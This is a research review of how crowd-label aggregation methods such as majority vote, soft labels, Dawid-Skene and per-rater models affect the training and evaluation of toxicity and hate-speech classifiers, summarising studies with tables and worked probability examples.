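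Suppose half of all comments are toxic, Ann mislabels 5% of comments, and Bob and Carl each mislabel 40%. Ann votes "toxic" on a comment and the other two vote "not toxic". The chance of these votes is $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ if the comment is toxic and $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$ if it is not. The comment therefore has an 89% chance of being toxic, even though its majority label is "not toxic".

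*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) proposed GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty. Rater $j$ is right about item $i$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's skill and a $\beta_i$ near zero means the item is so difficult that even an expert is guessing.

Both methods assume that each comment has one true label and that disagreement between raters comes from error. Suppose 25 raters, each right 80% of the time, vote on a comment, and ten of them call it toxic. If half of all comments are toxic, the Dawid-Skene calculation gives odds of $(0.8/0.2)^{10-15}$, or 1 to 1,024, that this comment is toxic. That result would be sensible if the raters were identifying a bird's species, but for toxicity it reduces the opinion of 40% of the raters to a probability of 0.1%.

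Recovering true answers more accurately does help where they exist. In an experiment that replaced the correct categories of products with simulated votes, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that, for one type of text classifier, Dawid-Skene labels led to F1 scores (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms) 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than majority labels did.

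Whether the probabilities from these methods are well calibrated depends on what they are meant to predict. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared them with gold labels on 39 datasets labeled by people, including Jigsaw's toxicity data. Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident, with average calibration errors of 13.6 and 13.7 percentage points. Plain vote shares were underconfident, with an error of 12.0 points. If each of 25 raters has a 60% chance of choosing the gold label, the majority chooses it 85% of the time, so a vote share of 60% understates the majority's reliability. This is a fault only if the goal is to predict the gold label, since a developer who wants to know how many people would object to a comment needs the vote share itself.

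### Tests on images

Cheng, Asi and Duchi tested their predictions on image datasets. The smallest, BlueBirds, has 108 images of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 crowd labels per image. They used a pretrained neural network to turn each image into features, which they reduced to 25 numbers. They then fitted both kinds of classifier with between 1 and 35 votes per image, tested them on held-out images, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Both classifiers made fewer errors with more votes, but the one fitted to all votes was clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

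"Accurate" here means agreeing with the raters' individual votes on the test images. Predicting the majority's answer for every image would maximize this agreement. So the classifier trained on individual votes came closer to that strategy than the one trained on majority labels, but the experiment doesn't show which was better at identifying the birds' species.

The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. Cheng, Asi and Duchi turned it into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not". On the full dataset they saw little difference between the two methods, because the raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and replacing unanimous votes with a majority label loses no information. They therefore kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of raters agreed. On these images, extra votes improved both classifiers, but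 the one fitted to majority labels improved less.

This is in some tension with their prediction that the gap should widen on easier tasks. In the model, even easy items get occasional dissenting votes, which show how easy each item is. If real raters are unanimous, taking the majority label loses no such information. Individual votes can therefore help only on datasets with a fair number of split votes, which toxicity datasets usually have.

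Cheng, Asi and Duchi ran a larger test on the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 with simulated raters. They took a trained neural network's probabilities for the ten categories, made them more decisive to imitate experts or less decisive to imitate careless workers, and drew votes from them. The classifier fitted to all votes had the lowest error, this time against the simulated true labels. Dawid-Skene and GLAD labels gave lower error than majority labels, and lower still when the classifier was trained on their probabilities instead of their final answers, but neither matched the individual votes.

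The simulation favored the individual votes, since the votes came from the same kind of model that the classifier was fitting. None of the three experiments was designed to produce the reversal that the theory predicts for a wrong model. The two with human votes offer some indirect evidence about that case, because real people are unlikely to follow a logistic curve exactly. The individual votes kept their advantage with as many as 35 votes per image on BlueBirds and 45 on CIFAR-10H, so the mismatch was probably small.

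### Applying the theory to toxicity

The theory assumes that all raters share one rule, and this is the assumption that fits toxicity worst. The repair allows some raters to follow the rule more closely than others, but not to follow a different one. Suppose 60% of raters object to swearing but not to insults, and the other 40% object to insults but not to swearing. A comment that contains only swearing will get about 60% "toxic" votes, and one that contains only insults will get about 40%. With a large enough panel, the majority labels follow the first group's standard on every comment. Under the theory, this would count as convergence on the correct direction, but the raters share no single direction, and the labels have dropped the second group's standard. Dawid-Skene would go further and give the second group's votes less weight, because they depart from the consensus more often.

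Individual votes preserve the 60/40 split, but a classifier trained on the pooled votes can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposing opinions from a single group of people who are all unsure. For that, the training data would need to include who cast each vote.

The results about direction also assume simple classifiers with fixed features and far more comments than weights. A modern toxicity classifier is a large neural network that learns its features and can fit almost any set of labels. That flexibility should reduce the mismatch that favors majority labels, but the proofs don't cover such a classifier, so only experiments on toxicity text can show which labels train it better.

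The calibration result requires much weaker assumptions. Any classifier that accurately learns the majority labels of random panels will predict a panel's majority label, even if the raters have nothing in common. Suppose a platform wants to hold back every comment that at least 30% of people find toxic. If it trains such a classifier on majority labels from five raters and sets the threshold at 0.3, it will hold back only comments that at least 39% of people find toxic. With 25 raters per comment, the figure rises to about 45%. The platform could correct for panels of five by lowering the threshold to 0.16, but in a dataset like Civil Comments, where the number of raters varies by comment, no single threshold is right for every comment.

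## Toxicity classifiers trained on majority labels, vote shares and individual votes

Researchers usually build toxicity classifiers by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and fine-tuning it on labeled comments. In experiments, classifiers trained on soft labels or individual votes nearly always predict how raters will divide over a comment better than those trained on majority labels. They have a smaller and less consistent advantage at predicting the majority label.

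### What each kind of label rewards

Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty, usually cross-entropy. If the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of $q$, the penalty for one comment is

$$-\left[\,p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

With majority labels, $p$ is 1 if most raters voted "toxic" and 0 otherwise. With soft labels, $p$ is the share of raters who voted "toxic".

The budget comment was decided by a 3–2 vote. Under the majority label, a classifier that gives that label a probability of 60% gets a penalty of 0.51, and one that gives it 99% gets only 0.01. Majority labels therefore reward certainty about every comment, and only similar comments with the opposite gold label keep the classifier from becoming certain. With the soft label, $p$ is 0.6, so the penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the classifier's probability matches the 60% vote share, and it rises to 1.85 at a probability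 of 99%.

Training on individual votes puts the budget comment into the data five times, with three copies labeled toxic and two labeled harmless. In logistic regression this gives the same result as soft labels, but a fine-tuned network can give a different result because it updates after every small batch and processes the five copies at different times. A comment with ten votes also counts ten times as much as a comment with one.

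### One output per rater

Neither method uses the identity of the raters, but the classifier in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) does. BERT turns each post into 768 numbers, and each rater has a small output layer that predicts her vote from them. The penalty for a post is the sum of the errors on the votes it received, so the shared part of the network learns from all the raters, while each output layer learns from one. To label a new post, the system predicts every rater's vote and takes the majority.

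This might help even when the goal is to predict majority labels. The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged by about three of 18 raters. Two posts with the same slur can get opposite majority labels just because different people saw them. A classifier trained on majority labels has to learn from that contradiction, even though each rater may have been consistent.

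Davani and colleagues tested their classifiers against the majority labels. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts with a hateful majority label, recall is the share of posts with that label that the classifier flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
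| A shared model with one output per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The shared model matched the gold labels better than the classifier trained on those majority labels did. On the 1,945 posts where the two disagreed, the shared model matched gold about two-thirds of the time. But the majority-label classifier flagged about 39% more posts than were hateful under the gold labels, while the shared model flagged almost exactly the right number. A higher threshold for the majority-label classifier might have closed part of the gap. The separate models did worst, probably because some raters had labeled too few posts to train one.

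The same problem appeared when Davani and colleagues used Reddit posts that 82 raters had labeled for six emotions. The shared model beat the classifier trained on majority labels on two of the six. After they dropped the raters with few labels, which left 53, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. It had a clearer advantage in recognizing contested posts. On the Gab posts and nearly all the emotions, the spread of its predicted votes tracked the raters' disagreement better than the majority-label classifier's probabilities did.

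In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) dealt with the shortage of labels by grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output. They used 40 datasets in 18 languages, 13 of them on hate speech, and scored every classifier against majority labels. On hate speech, classifiers trained on majority labels averaged an F1 of 61.2, while a shared model with an output for each group averaged 73.9.

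Some of that gap seems to come from failed training. On the English Gab posts, the majority-label classifier scored 47.4, almost exactly what it would get by calling every post harmless. On the isiZulu posts it scored 21.0, about what it would get by giving the same answer every time, while the shared model scored 89.7. The raters had agreed unanimously on 81% of the isiZulu posts, so the two sets of training labels can't have differed enough to explain this. Without these two datasets, the shared model's average advantage falls from 12.7 points to 6.3.

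### The same classifiers against two targets

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, covering 14 training methods on six datasets. Three of the datasets concern offensive language: English tweets about Brexit labeled for hate speech, English tweets labeled for offensiveness, and Arabic tweets labeled for misogyny. The others cover logical inference, moral sentiment and legal problems. Two of the paper's six metrics compare a classifier's answers with the majority labels. The other four compare its probabilities with the raters' votes, for instance by measuring how much the predicted and actual vote shares overlap.

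Individual votes and soft labels each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, language model and metric. Most of the exceptions involve one kind of metric, as the table shows.

| Settings | Individual votes clearly better | Soft labels clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets, scored against votes | 49 of 52 | 50 of 52 |
| All datasets, scored against majority labels | 19 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
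| Offensive language, scored against votes | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Offensive language, scored against majority labels | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

So a developer who wants to know how many people will object to a comment has a strong reason to keep the votes. If the goal is to predict the majority's yes-or-no answer about offensive language, keeping them is about as likely to hurt as to help. The size of the language model may also matter. Outside the Arabic dataset, which had only about 1,000 tweets with three votes each, all the exceptions involved LLaMA 3, which has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 100 million for the smaller models.

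Two of the 14 methods train on the majority labels but give more weight to comments whose raters usually side with the majority, on the theory that those raters are more reliable. In Kurniawan and colleagues' ranking of the 13 alternatives to plain majority labels, averaged over the settings, these two methods came ninth and tenth. Individual votes and soft labels, which are among the simplest methods, came first and second.

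However, training on individual votes takes more computation. The inference dataset has 100 votes per item, so keeping them separate makes the training data 100 times as large. On that dataset, LLaMA 3 did clearly better with individual votes than with soft labels, and training on soft labels for equally long didn't produce the same gain. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from seeing one vote at a time because it doesn't have to reproduce the whole distribution at every step, but they didn't test this.

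The test target also mattered in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, where Ohman and Koufakou (2026) trained classifiers on the emotions that three readers found in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They concluded that hard labels may give the highest F1, while soft labels give predictions that better reflect how the readers differed. Their hard labels counted an emotion as present if any reader chose it, so this is not a result about majority voting. Fairness is another possible target, and *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that keep rater variation can make classifiers fairer than majority labels do, but only under certain configurations.

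### A reversal on Civil Comments

In one toxicity experiment, training on labels that agreed better with the gold standard produced a classifier that agreed with it less. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, used 25,500 comments from Civil Comments that a second pool of raters had relabeled. The organizers of that pool had chosen raters partly by whether they identified as African American or LGBTQ. Wright and Augenstein treated the original crowd's labels as gold, trained RoBERTa on labels derived from the second pool's votes, and tested it against the gold labels on other comments.

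Wright and Augenstein used four methods to turn the votes into soft labels. Two use only the vote counts. The simpler one gives the budget comment its vote share of 60%, and the other, softmax, exaggerates the majority's lead and gives it 73%. The other two methods, the Dawid-Skene algorithm and MACE, estimate how reliable each rater is. MACE does this by trying to identify raters who answer without reading. They also combined all four methods in various ways.

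Agreement with gold here means how often the more probable answer in each soft label matched the gold label. The two methods based on vote counts agreed with gold on 78.4% of comments, Dawid-Skene on 73.3% and MACE on 73.1%. Yet over 20 training runs, classifiers trained on the vote-count labels had significantly lower F1 scores than those trained on Dawid-Skene or MACE labels. Classifiers trained on the combined labels, which agreed with gold on about 75.5% of comments, performed close to the best. Because the test labels came from the same crowd as the gold labels, a mismatched target can't explain this result in the way it could if the test had used vote shares.

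Wright and Augenstein suggest that the cause may be the subjectivity of the task and the change of raters between training and testing. That would explain why all the training labels agreed only modestly with gold, but it doesn't by itself explain why the order reversed. The difference between the two measures may have contributed. Percentage agreement can be higher for labels that rarely mark comments as toxic. The F1 they used averages the scores for toxic and harmless comments, so a classifier that misses most of the toxic ones gets a low score. If few comments had a vote share above one half, a classifier trained on those shares would flag very few comments, and its F1 would be low even though its training labels had high agreement. Cohen's kappa for each set of labels would help show whether this happened.

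The second pool's majority labels (hard labels) also agree with gold as often as its vote shares (soft labels) do, because the more probable answer in a vote share is the majority label. But training on the majority labels gave an F1 almost 20 points lower than training on gold, and Wright and Augenstein report that soft labels generally did much better than the majority labels.

The experiment gives no reason to throw gold labels away. When Wright and Augenstein trained classifiers on gold and soft labels together, toxicity detection did slightly better than with gold alone, and the differences between kinds of soft label mostly disappeared. The results on their other tasks varied:

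- In recognizing whether one sentence follows from another, and in finding causal claims in medical text, soft labels alone beat gold alone, and adding gold to soft labels made the classifier worse.
- In tagging parts of speech, gold alone was best.

Gold labels helped most where they resembled the test labels. In the first two tasks, the training sets had fewer than 1,000 items, and the test labels came from different datasets with their own standards. The gold labels for parts of speech were closer to the test labels, because researchers had made them by correcting the output of a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the test set also consisted of *Wall Street Journal* articles. For toxicity, the gold and test labels came from the same crowd.

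### Learning whose votes to trust

In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a small set of trusted labels to decide how much weight each vote should get. One dataset contained questions that people asked chatbots, sorted into 15 categories, and the other contained the chatbots' responses, classified as toxic or not. Three people and three language models labeled each training item. The team tested on 2,000 items from each dataset and treated a single label per item as the truth.

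Their method alternates between two steps. The first step adjusts the voters' weights to reduce the classifier's errors on 1,000 trusted labels, focusing on the group of items where the classifier does worst. It does this by calculating how a small change in the weights would affect those errors. The second step trains the classifier a little further on the reweighted soft labels. The weights depend on the text, so the same person's vote can count for more on one item than on another. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups of items.

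| Training | Questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous items only | 30.6% | 79.7% |
| Majority labels | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| A separate model for each labeler | 70.7% | 81.1% |
| Vote shares | 74.8% | 85.5% |
| Learned weights | 78.4% | 89.8% |

Vote shares beat majority labels by 6 points on responses, even though the target was a single label, but by only 1 point on questions. The learned weights did better still, but they had the advantage of using the 1,000 trusted labels, which the other methods in the table did not use. A classifier trained on those labels alone was about 85% accurate on responses, nearly as good as one trained on the vote shares of all 28,194 responses and better than one trained on their majority labels. On questions, where it had to learn 15 categories from the same number of labels, it was only 65% accurate. A small set of labels made to the standard of the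 test can therefore train a better classifier than a much larger set of majority labels, if the task is simple enough.

### Contested comments in training and testing

If a majority label is unreliable on contested comments, leaving those comments out of the training data might help more than describing the vote more exactly. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence for this in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They collected five votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter, and removed the work of raters who did badly on tweets with clear answers. They made three training sets of 900 tweets each, one with unanimous votes, one with 4–1 votes and one with 3–2 votes. They used majority labels for both training and testing.

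A classifier trained on the unanimous tweets had an F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.734 for the 4–1 tweets and 0.639 for the 3–2 tweets. A classifier trained on an older collection of abusive tweets, none of them on these subjects, scored higher than the 3–2 classifier, at 0.667. Adding the 3–2 tweets to the other two sets increased the training data by half but lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.745.

The contested labels still held useful information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the labels of the 3–2 tweets with random ones, F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.505. They also read the tweets and found mostly rhetorical questions, anger at nobody in particular and remarks that needed more context, which suggests that careless voting did not cause most of the splits.

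The results also depended on which tweets were in the test.

| Training tweets | Tested on unanimous | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unanimous | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 900 with 3–2 votes | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 1,800 unanimous or 4–1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Training on contested tweets made classifiers much worse on clear cases. On contested test tweets, it worked slightly better than training on the same number of unanimous tweets, but training on the larger set of clearer tweets worked best in every test. This favors labels that nearly everyone accepts. But it doesn't compare majority labels with soft labels, because a tweet that three of five raters found offensive got the same label as one that offended all five. Kurniawan and colleagues made that comparison in tests that included this collection. With their smaller language model, soft labels and individual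 votes both beat majority labels on all six metrics. With LLaMA 3, they did so only on the metrics that use the votes. Contested tweets may therefore do less harm when their labels show the vote split, although neither team tested whether soft labels would make the 3–2 tweets worth including.

Every classifier in the table did much worse on the 3–2 tweets. So did 81 systems from OffensEval, a 2020 competition on offensive tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues collected new votes on part of its test set and found that the systems' average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets and 0.656 on 3–2 tweets. The overall scores had looked excellent because only about a tenth of the tweets had 3–2 votes.

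Soft labels don't seem to prevent this fall. In the HateXplain dataset, three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained one BERT classifier on the majority labels and another on soft labels. Both were about 80% accurate on posts where the raters agreed and about 58% accurate where they disagreed, a fall of 22 points. A model with one output per rater fell by 28 points, and correctly classified only 24.5% of the offensive posts that raters disagreed on. This is much worse than Davani and colleagues' result on Gab. Three further attempts to fix the classifiers also failed, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects have to address the problem earlier, when they collect labels.

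Accuracy requires one correct answer per post, which in HateXplain is normally the majority label. Much of the fall in accuracy would then happen with any classifier. Suppose 60% of potential raters would call a post hate speech, 40% would call it offensive, and three of them vote. The chance of two votes for hate speech and one for offensive is $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, and the chance of the reverse is $3 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.288$. So when the vote splits, the majority label matches the more popular answer among potential raters only 60% of the time, and a classifier that always predicted that answer would be 60% accurate on such posts. The figure is the same when five raters split 3–2.

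Real posts will vary in how evenly opinion divides, so 60% is not an exact ceiling for HateXplain. But it suggests that the 58% result reflects a limit of the test more than a failure of soft labels. Better training labels can't help a classifier predict which three people were on the panel, but they can lower its confidence. On its errors at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language, the model with one output per rater had an average confidence of 0.50, against 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority labels. This is an advantage for a platform that sends doubtful posts to human moderators, because confident errors are harder to catch.

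Some researchers avoid unreliable test labels by leaving out contested items. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) scores soft-label classifiers by F1 on high-agreement test sets, where the right answer is fairly certain. This gives a fairer measure of accuracy on clear cases, but it doesn't show how a classifier handles comments people disagree about.

### Majority labels as examples in a prompt

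Developers can also put labeled examples into a language model's prompt and ask it to label new text, without training it. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, asked whether majority labels make poor examples. They reasoned, much as Davani and colleagues did, that if different raters are in the majority on different examples, the labels in the prompt don't follow any one person's standard, and the model may treat the link between text and label as noise.

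The experiments tested six models, including LLaMA 3 and GPT-4o mini, on labeling emotions and moral sentiments, not toxicity. Each prompt contained 45 examples. The examples and their order stayed the same, but the labels were either the merged ones or those of a single rater. The models also received examples with shuffled labels, to show how each model would answer if it learned nothing from the examples.

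The models did worse with merged labels than with most individual raters' labels, and the merged labels ranked on average at the 22nd percentile of raters for performance. Merged labels also improved results over the shuffled examples less than a typical rater's labels did. The models tended to do better with labels from raters who disagreed more with the majority. Chochlakis and colleagues found this pattern in 17 of the 24 trends they measured. Six of those 17 were statistically significant, compared with one trend in the opposite direction. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the trends split about evenly between the two directions.

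Chochlakis and colleagues scored each prompt against labels from the same source as its examples. A model given one rater's labels had to predict that rater's labels, and a model given merged labels had to predict merged labels, so this result doesn't show that an individual's labels would help a model predict the gold labels. One person with consistent habits may be easier to predict than a majority whose membership keeps changing. The models also started out closer to some raters than to others, and starting closer was associated with better final performance.

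Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that other factors hurt the models more than merging labels does. A much smaller BERT-based classifier trained on merged labels did far better than all six models, so a classifier can learn a lot from majority labels. The six models did worse mainly because the labels in the prompt did little to change how they applied each emotion or moral category. All six date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may follow examples more closely.

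## Who is asked, and what they are asked

Researchers scored all of these classifiers and language models against gold-standard labels that depended on whom they asked and what they asked. Labels can therefore match a gold standard closely and still miss the judgment that a toxicity filter needs.

### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) compared how people rate posts about their own group with how outsiders rate them. It collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Jews, Muslims and women. The 2,520 original posts came from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The rest were the same posts placed between an earlier comment and a reply that GPT-4o had written. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each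 post. All six answered the same question, how toxic the post would be to that group, from 1 to 5. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw toxicity that members didn't, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, the reverse was more common. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because two panels of three from the same group would also disagree on contested posts. But chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since members' and outsiders' ratings also differed significantly overall.

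Suvarna and colleagues treated the members' labels as the gold standard, which makes sense when the question is how the group would react. They then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on three sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts.

| Training labels | Match with members' labels | Posts right, of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% | 484 |
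| Merged | 74.9% | 501 |
| Members' | 75.2% | 503 |

Most projects would have used the merged labels as gold. The members' labels contain errors by that standard, yet a model trained on them predicted members' judgments at least as well as one trained on the merged labels. Its lead over that model was only two posts, which is too few to mean anything. It beat the model trained on the outsiders' labels by 19 posts, which is better evidence but comes from a single comparison. Because the test used the members' labels, it shows only that a group's judgments help to predict that group's judgments. The order might have been reversed if the test had used the outsiders' labels.

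Training the model on any labels at all also mattered more than whose labels they were, since even the outsiders' labels raised its accuracy by 8 points. Existing tools did poorly. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, matched the members' labels on 58.6% of posts, which is about how well a program that flagged nothing would do, since about 60% of the posts are harmless.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed for use among themselves. For each slur, six to nine members of the community that had reclaimed it judged 100 posts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows for many raters), was between 0.06 and 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.47 in ModelCitizens. Reclaimed slurs are especially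 hard to judge because their meaning depends on who is speaking, and the raters often couldn't tell. The panels were also small and recruited through professional networks in AI. Still, a majority vote among three members would be an unreliable gold standard for such posts.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Most rating pools contain few members of any small group. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, a panel of five drawn at random has no member of it 59% of the time. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict the ratings that absent group members would have given. They used a dataset in which five people had rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and had answered questions about themselves.

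Their system has two parts. The first, based on RoBERTa, reads the comment along with a short description of a rater, including her age, race, politics and experience of toxic content, and predicts her rating. The second, based on the language model GPT-2, identifies the group the comment targets. The system then predicts the ratings of raters in that group. It needs only a description of each rater, whereas Davani and colleagues' classifier, which has a separate output for each rater, needs past votes from everyone it predicts.

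A model given only the comment was off by 0.76 points when predicting the average rating from members of the targeted group, compared with 0.59 for the full system. The full system is less reliable at identifying which groups a comment targets. Of 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand, it identified the groups exactly in 58% and at least partly correctly in 81%.

A model given only a rater's race, her social media use and whether she considered toxic posts a problem predicted individual ratings as well as one given her full demographic profile. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as having one opinion. They suggest that platforms use the predictions to find comments on which to consult the group's members, not to replace them.

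### Experts and the crowd

Companies often get their gold labels from staff who write and apply the safety rules. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Google researchers, compared such labels with ratings from a crowd. Trust-and-safety experts gave one gold label to each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A crowd of 123 Americans of varied age, race and gender then rated every conversation. The researchers excluded 19 of them whose work looked careless, for instance because they answered too fast or always gave the same answers.

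| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd majority matched gold on 66% of conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.32). Individual votes matched gold less well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.20. With 104 raters, random variation has little effect on the majority, so most of its disagreement with gold must come from a real difference between the crowd and the experts.

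Knowledge of company policy explains part of the difference. The experts marked a cheerful exchange about Fourth of July fireworks as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Of the five kinds of reason for calling a conversation unsafe, the crowd and the experts agreed least on policy guidelines, at 0.13, and most on political affiliation, at 0.40. The experts also cited bias about gender or sexuality more often, for 11.5% of conversations compared with the crowd's 2.8%. On conversations about gender and sexism, agreement was 0.08, although the crowd's votes were fairly consistent from one conversation to the next. Wang, Díaz and colleagues take that consistency as a sign that confusion did not cause the disagreement.

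The crowd raters also disagreed with each other. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. The experts labeled this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters but only 44% of White raters. Overall, though, no racial group agreed closely with the experts. Agreement with the gold labels ranged from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latino raters, and the differences between groups may be due to chance.

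Wang, Díaz and colleagues propose treating the gap as a difference in expertise instead of inaccuracy by the crowd. The experts know the company's rules, while the crowd knows how such conversations come across to people like themselves. This reading is reasonable, but the dataset contains nothing about the experts' backgrounds, so nobody can check how far their labels reflect policy rather than personal views. A developer who selects raters by their agreement with these gold labels will get people who are good at guessing company policy. That suits a filter that has to enforce the policy, but it is a poor way to find out which answers will upset users.

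### Minority opinions about sexism

Merging votes also affects which kinds of toxicity remain in a dataset. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied this in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, using two collections of posts labeled for sexism. In the larger one, three raters judged each post and could choose among eleven kinds of sexism, and an expert settled disagreements. Pandya and colleagues compared the majority labels and the expert's labels with "minority labels", the option the fewest raters chose for each post.

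They singled out five kinds of sexism that are harmful or easy to overlook: threats, dehumanization, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating individual women. These made up 26.1% of the minority labels, compared with 10.9% of the majority labels and 12.0% of the expert's. Many posts fit several categories, and most raters choose the most obvious one. If a post contains a gendered slur and calls for a woman's imprisonment, the majority label may record only the slur.

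Trained classifiers showed the same merging. BERT identified condescending advice in 0.15% of posts after training on majority labels, and in 1.47% after training on the expert's. The expert's labels would therefore better serve a platform that wants to catch condescension, even though the two sets of labels match on 84% of posts.

The minority votes may simply be mistakes. Random mistakes would produce the same pattern, because they are as likely to fall on rare categories as on common ones. A rater who chose among the eleven categories at random would pick one of those five 45% of the time.

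The second collection, which has five votes per post and only two labels, sexist or not, gives another reason for caution. Raters were unanimous on 66% of posts, so switching from majority to minority labels reversed the label on the other 34%. Yet the share of test posts labeled sexist rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%. Dissenters must therefore have rejected the label "sexist" almost as often as they wanted to add it, so they were not, on the whole, people who noticed sexism that others had missed. The increase was larger in the predictions of classifiers trained on minority labels. BERT labeled 43% of posts sexist, compared with 31% after training on majority labels, and RoBERTa labeled 49%, compared with 28%.

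Pandya and colleagues checked the objection by having an expert review 100 posts with split votes from each collection. The expert decided whether the dissenting label was noise or had a reasonable justification, and found it justifiable in 76% of cases in the larger collection and 69% in the smaller. GPT-3.5's classifications matched the expert's 87% of the time. The test is lenient, because a person who looks for a justification can often find one for a label chosen by accident. Most of the justifiable dissent in the larger collection also came from raters choosing different categories that both fit, which is not much of a disagreement about sexism. Even with this lenient test, about a quarter to a third of the split votes contained an error.

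Fleisig and colleagues' results are independent evidence that not all dissent is error. Adding the rater's description cut their model's average error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points. A description can't help predict random slips, but it might help predict careless habits. Nearly every rater in that dataset had a unique combination of answers, so the model could have learned from the description that a particular rater always clicks zero.

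### Separating dissent from error

When some dissent is opinion and some is carelessness, a project needs a way to remove the careless labels and keep the differences of opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE, the method for detecting raters who answer without reading. MACE assumes that every item has one right answer, whereas NUTMEG allows each group of raters its own, so people from different groups can disagree without anyone being wrong.

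In this model, each rater has a competence $\theta$, the share of items on which she makes an effort. When she does, she always gives her own group's answer. Otherwise she picks a label by habit, whatever the item contains, and matches her group's answer with some probability $g$. Her chance of giving that answer is therefore

$$\theta + (1-\theta)g$$

NUTMEG uses only the votes and each rater's group as input. Like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, it estimates the raters' reliability and the right answers together, but it measures each rater's reliability by how often she agrees with others in her own group.

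Suppose five raters each have a competence of 0.8 and otherwise guess evenly between two labels, so each gives her group's answer 90% of the time. Four belong to a larger group and call a comment toxic. The fifth belongs to a smaller group and calls it harmless. If we assume a single right answer, the odds that the comment is toxic are $9^{4-1}$, or 729 to 1, and the fifth vote is almost certainly an error. If she often dissents like this, MACE will also rate her as incompetent. If we instead assume that each group has its own answer, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that the larger group's answer is "toxic" and 9 to 1 that the smaller group's is "harmless".

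Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated votes, for which they knew the right answers. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in the smaller group, and collected five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume a single answer got more of the smaller group's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A project that uses MACE scores to dismiss raters may therefore dismiss good raters from a small group.

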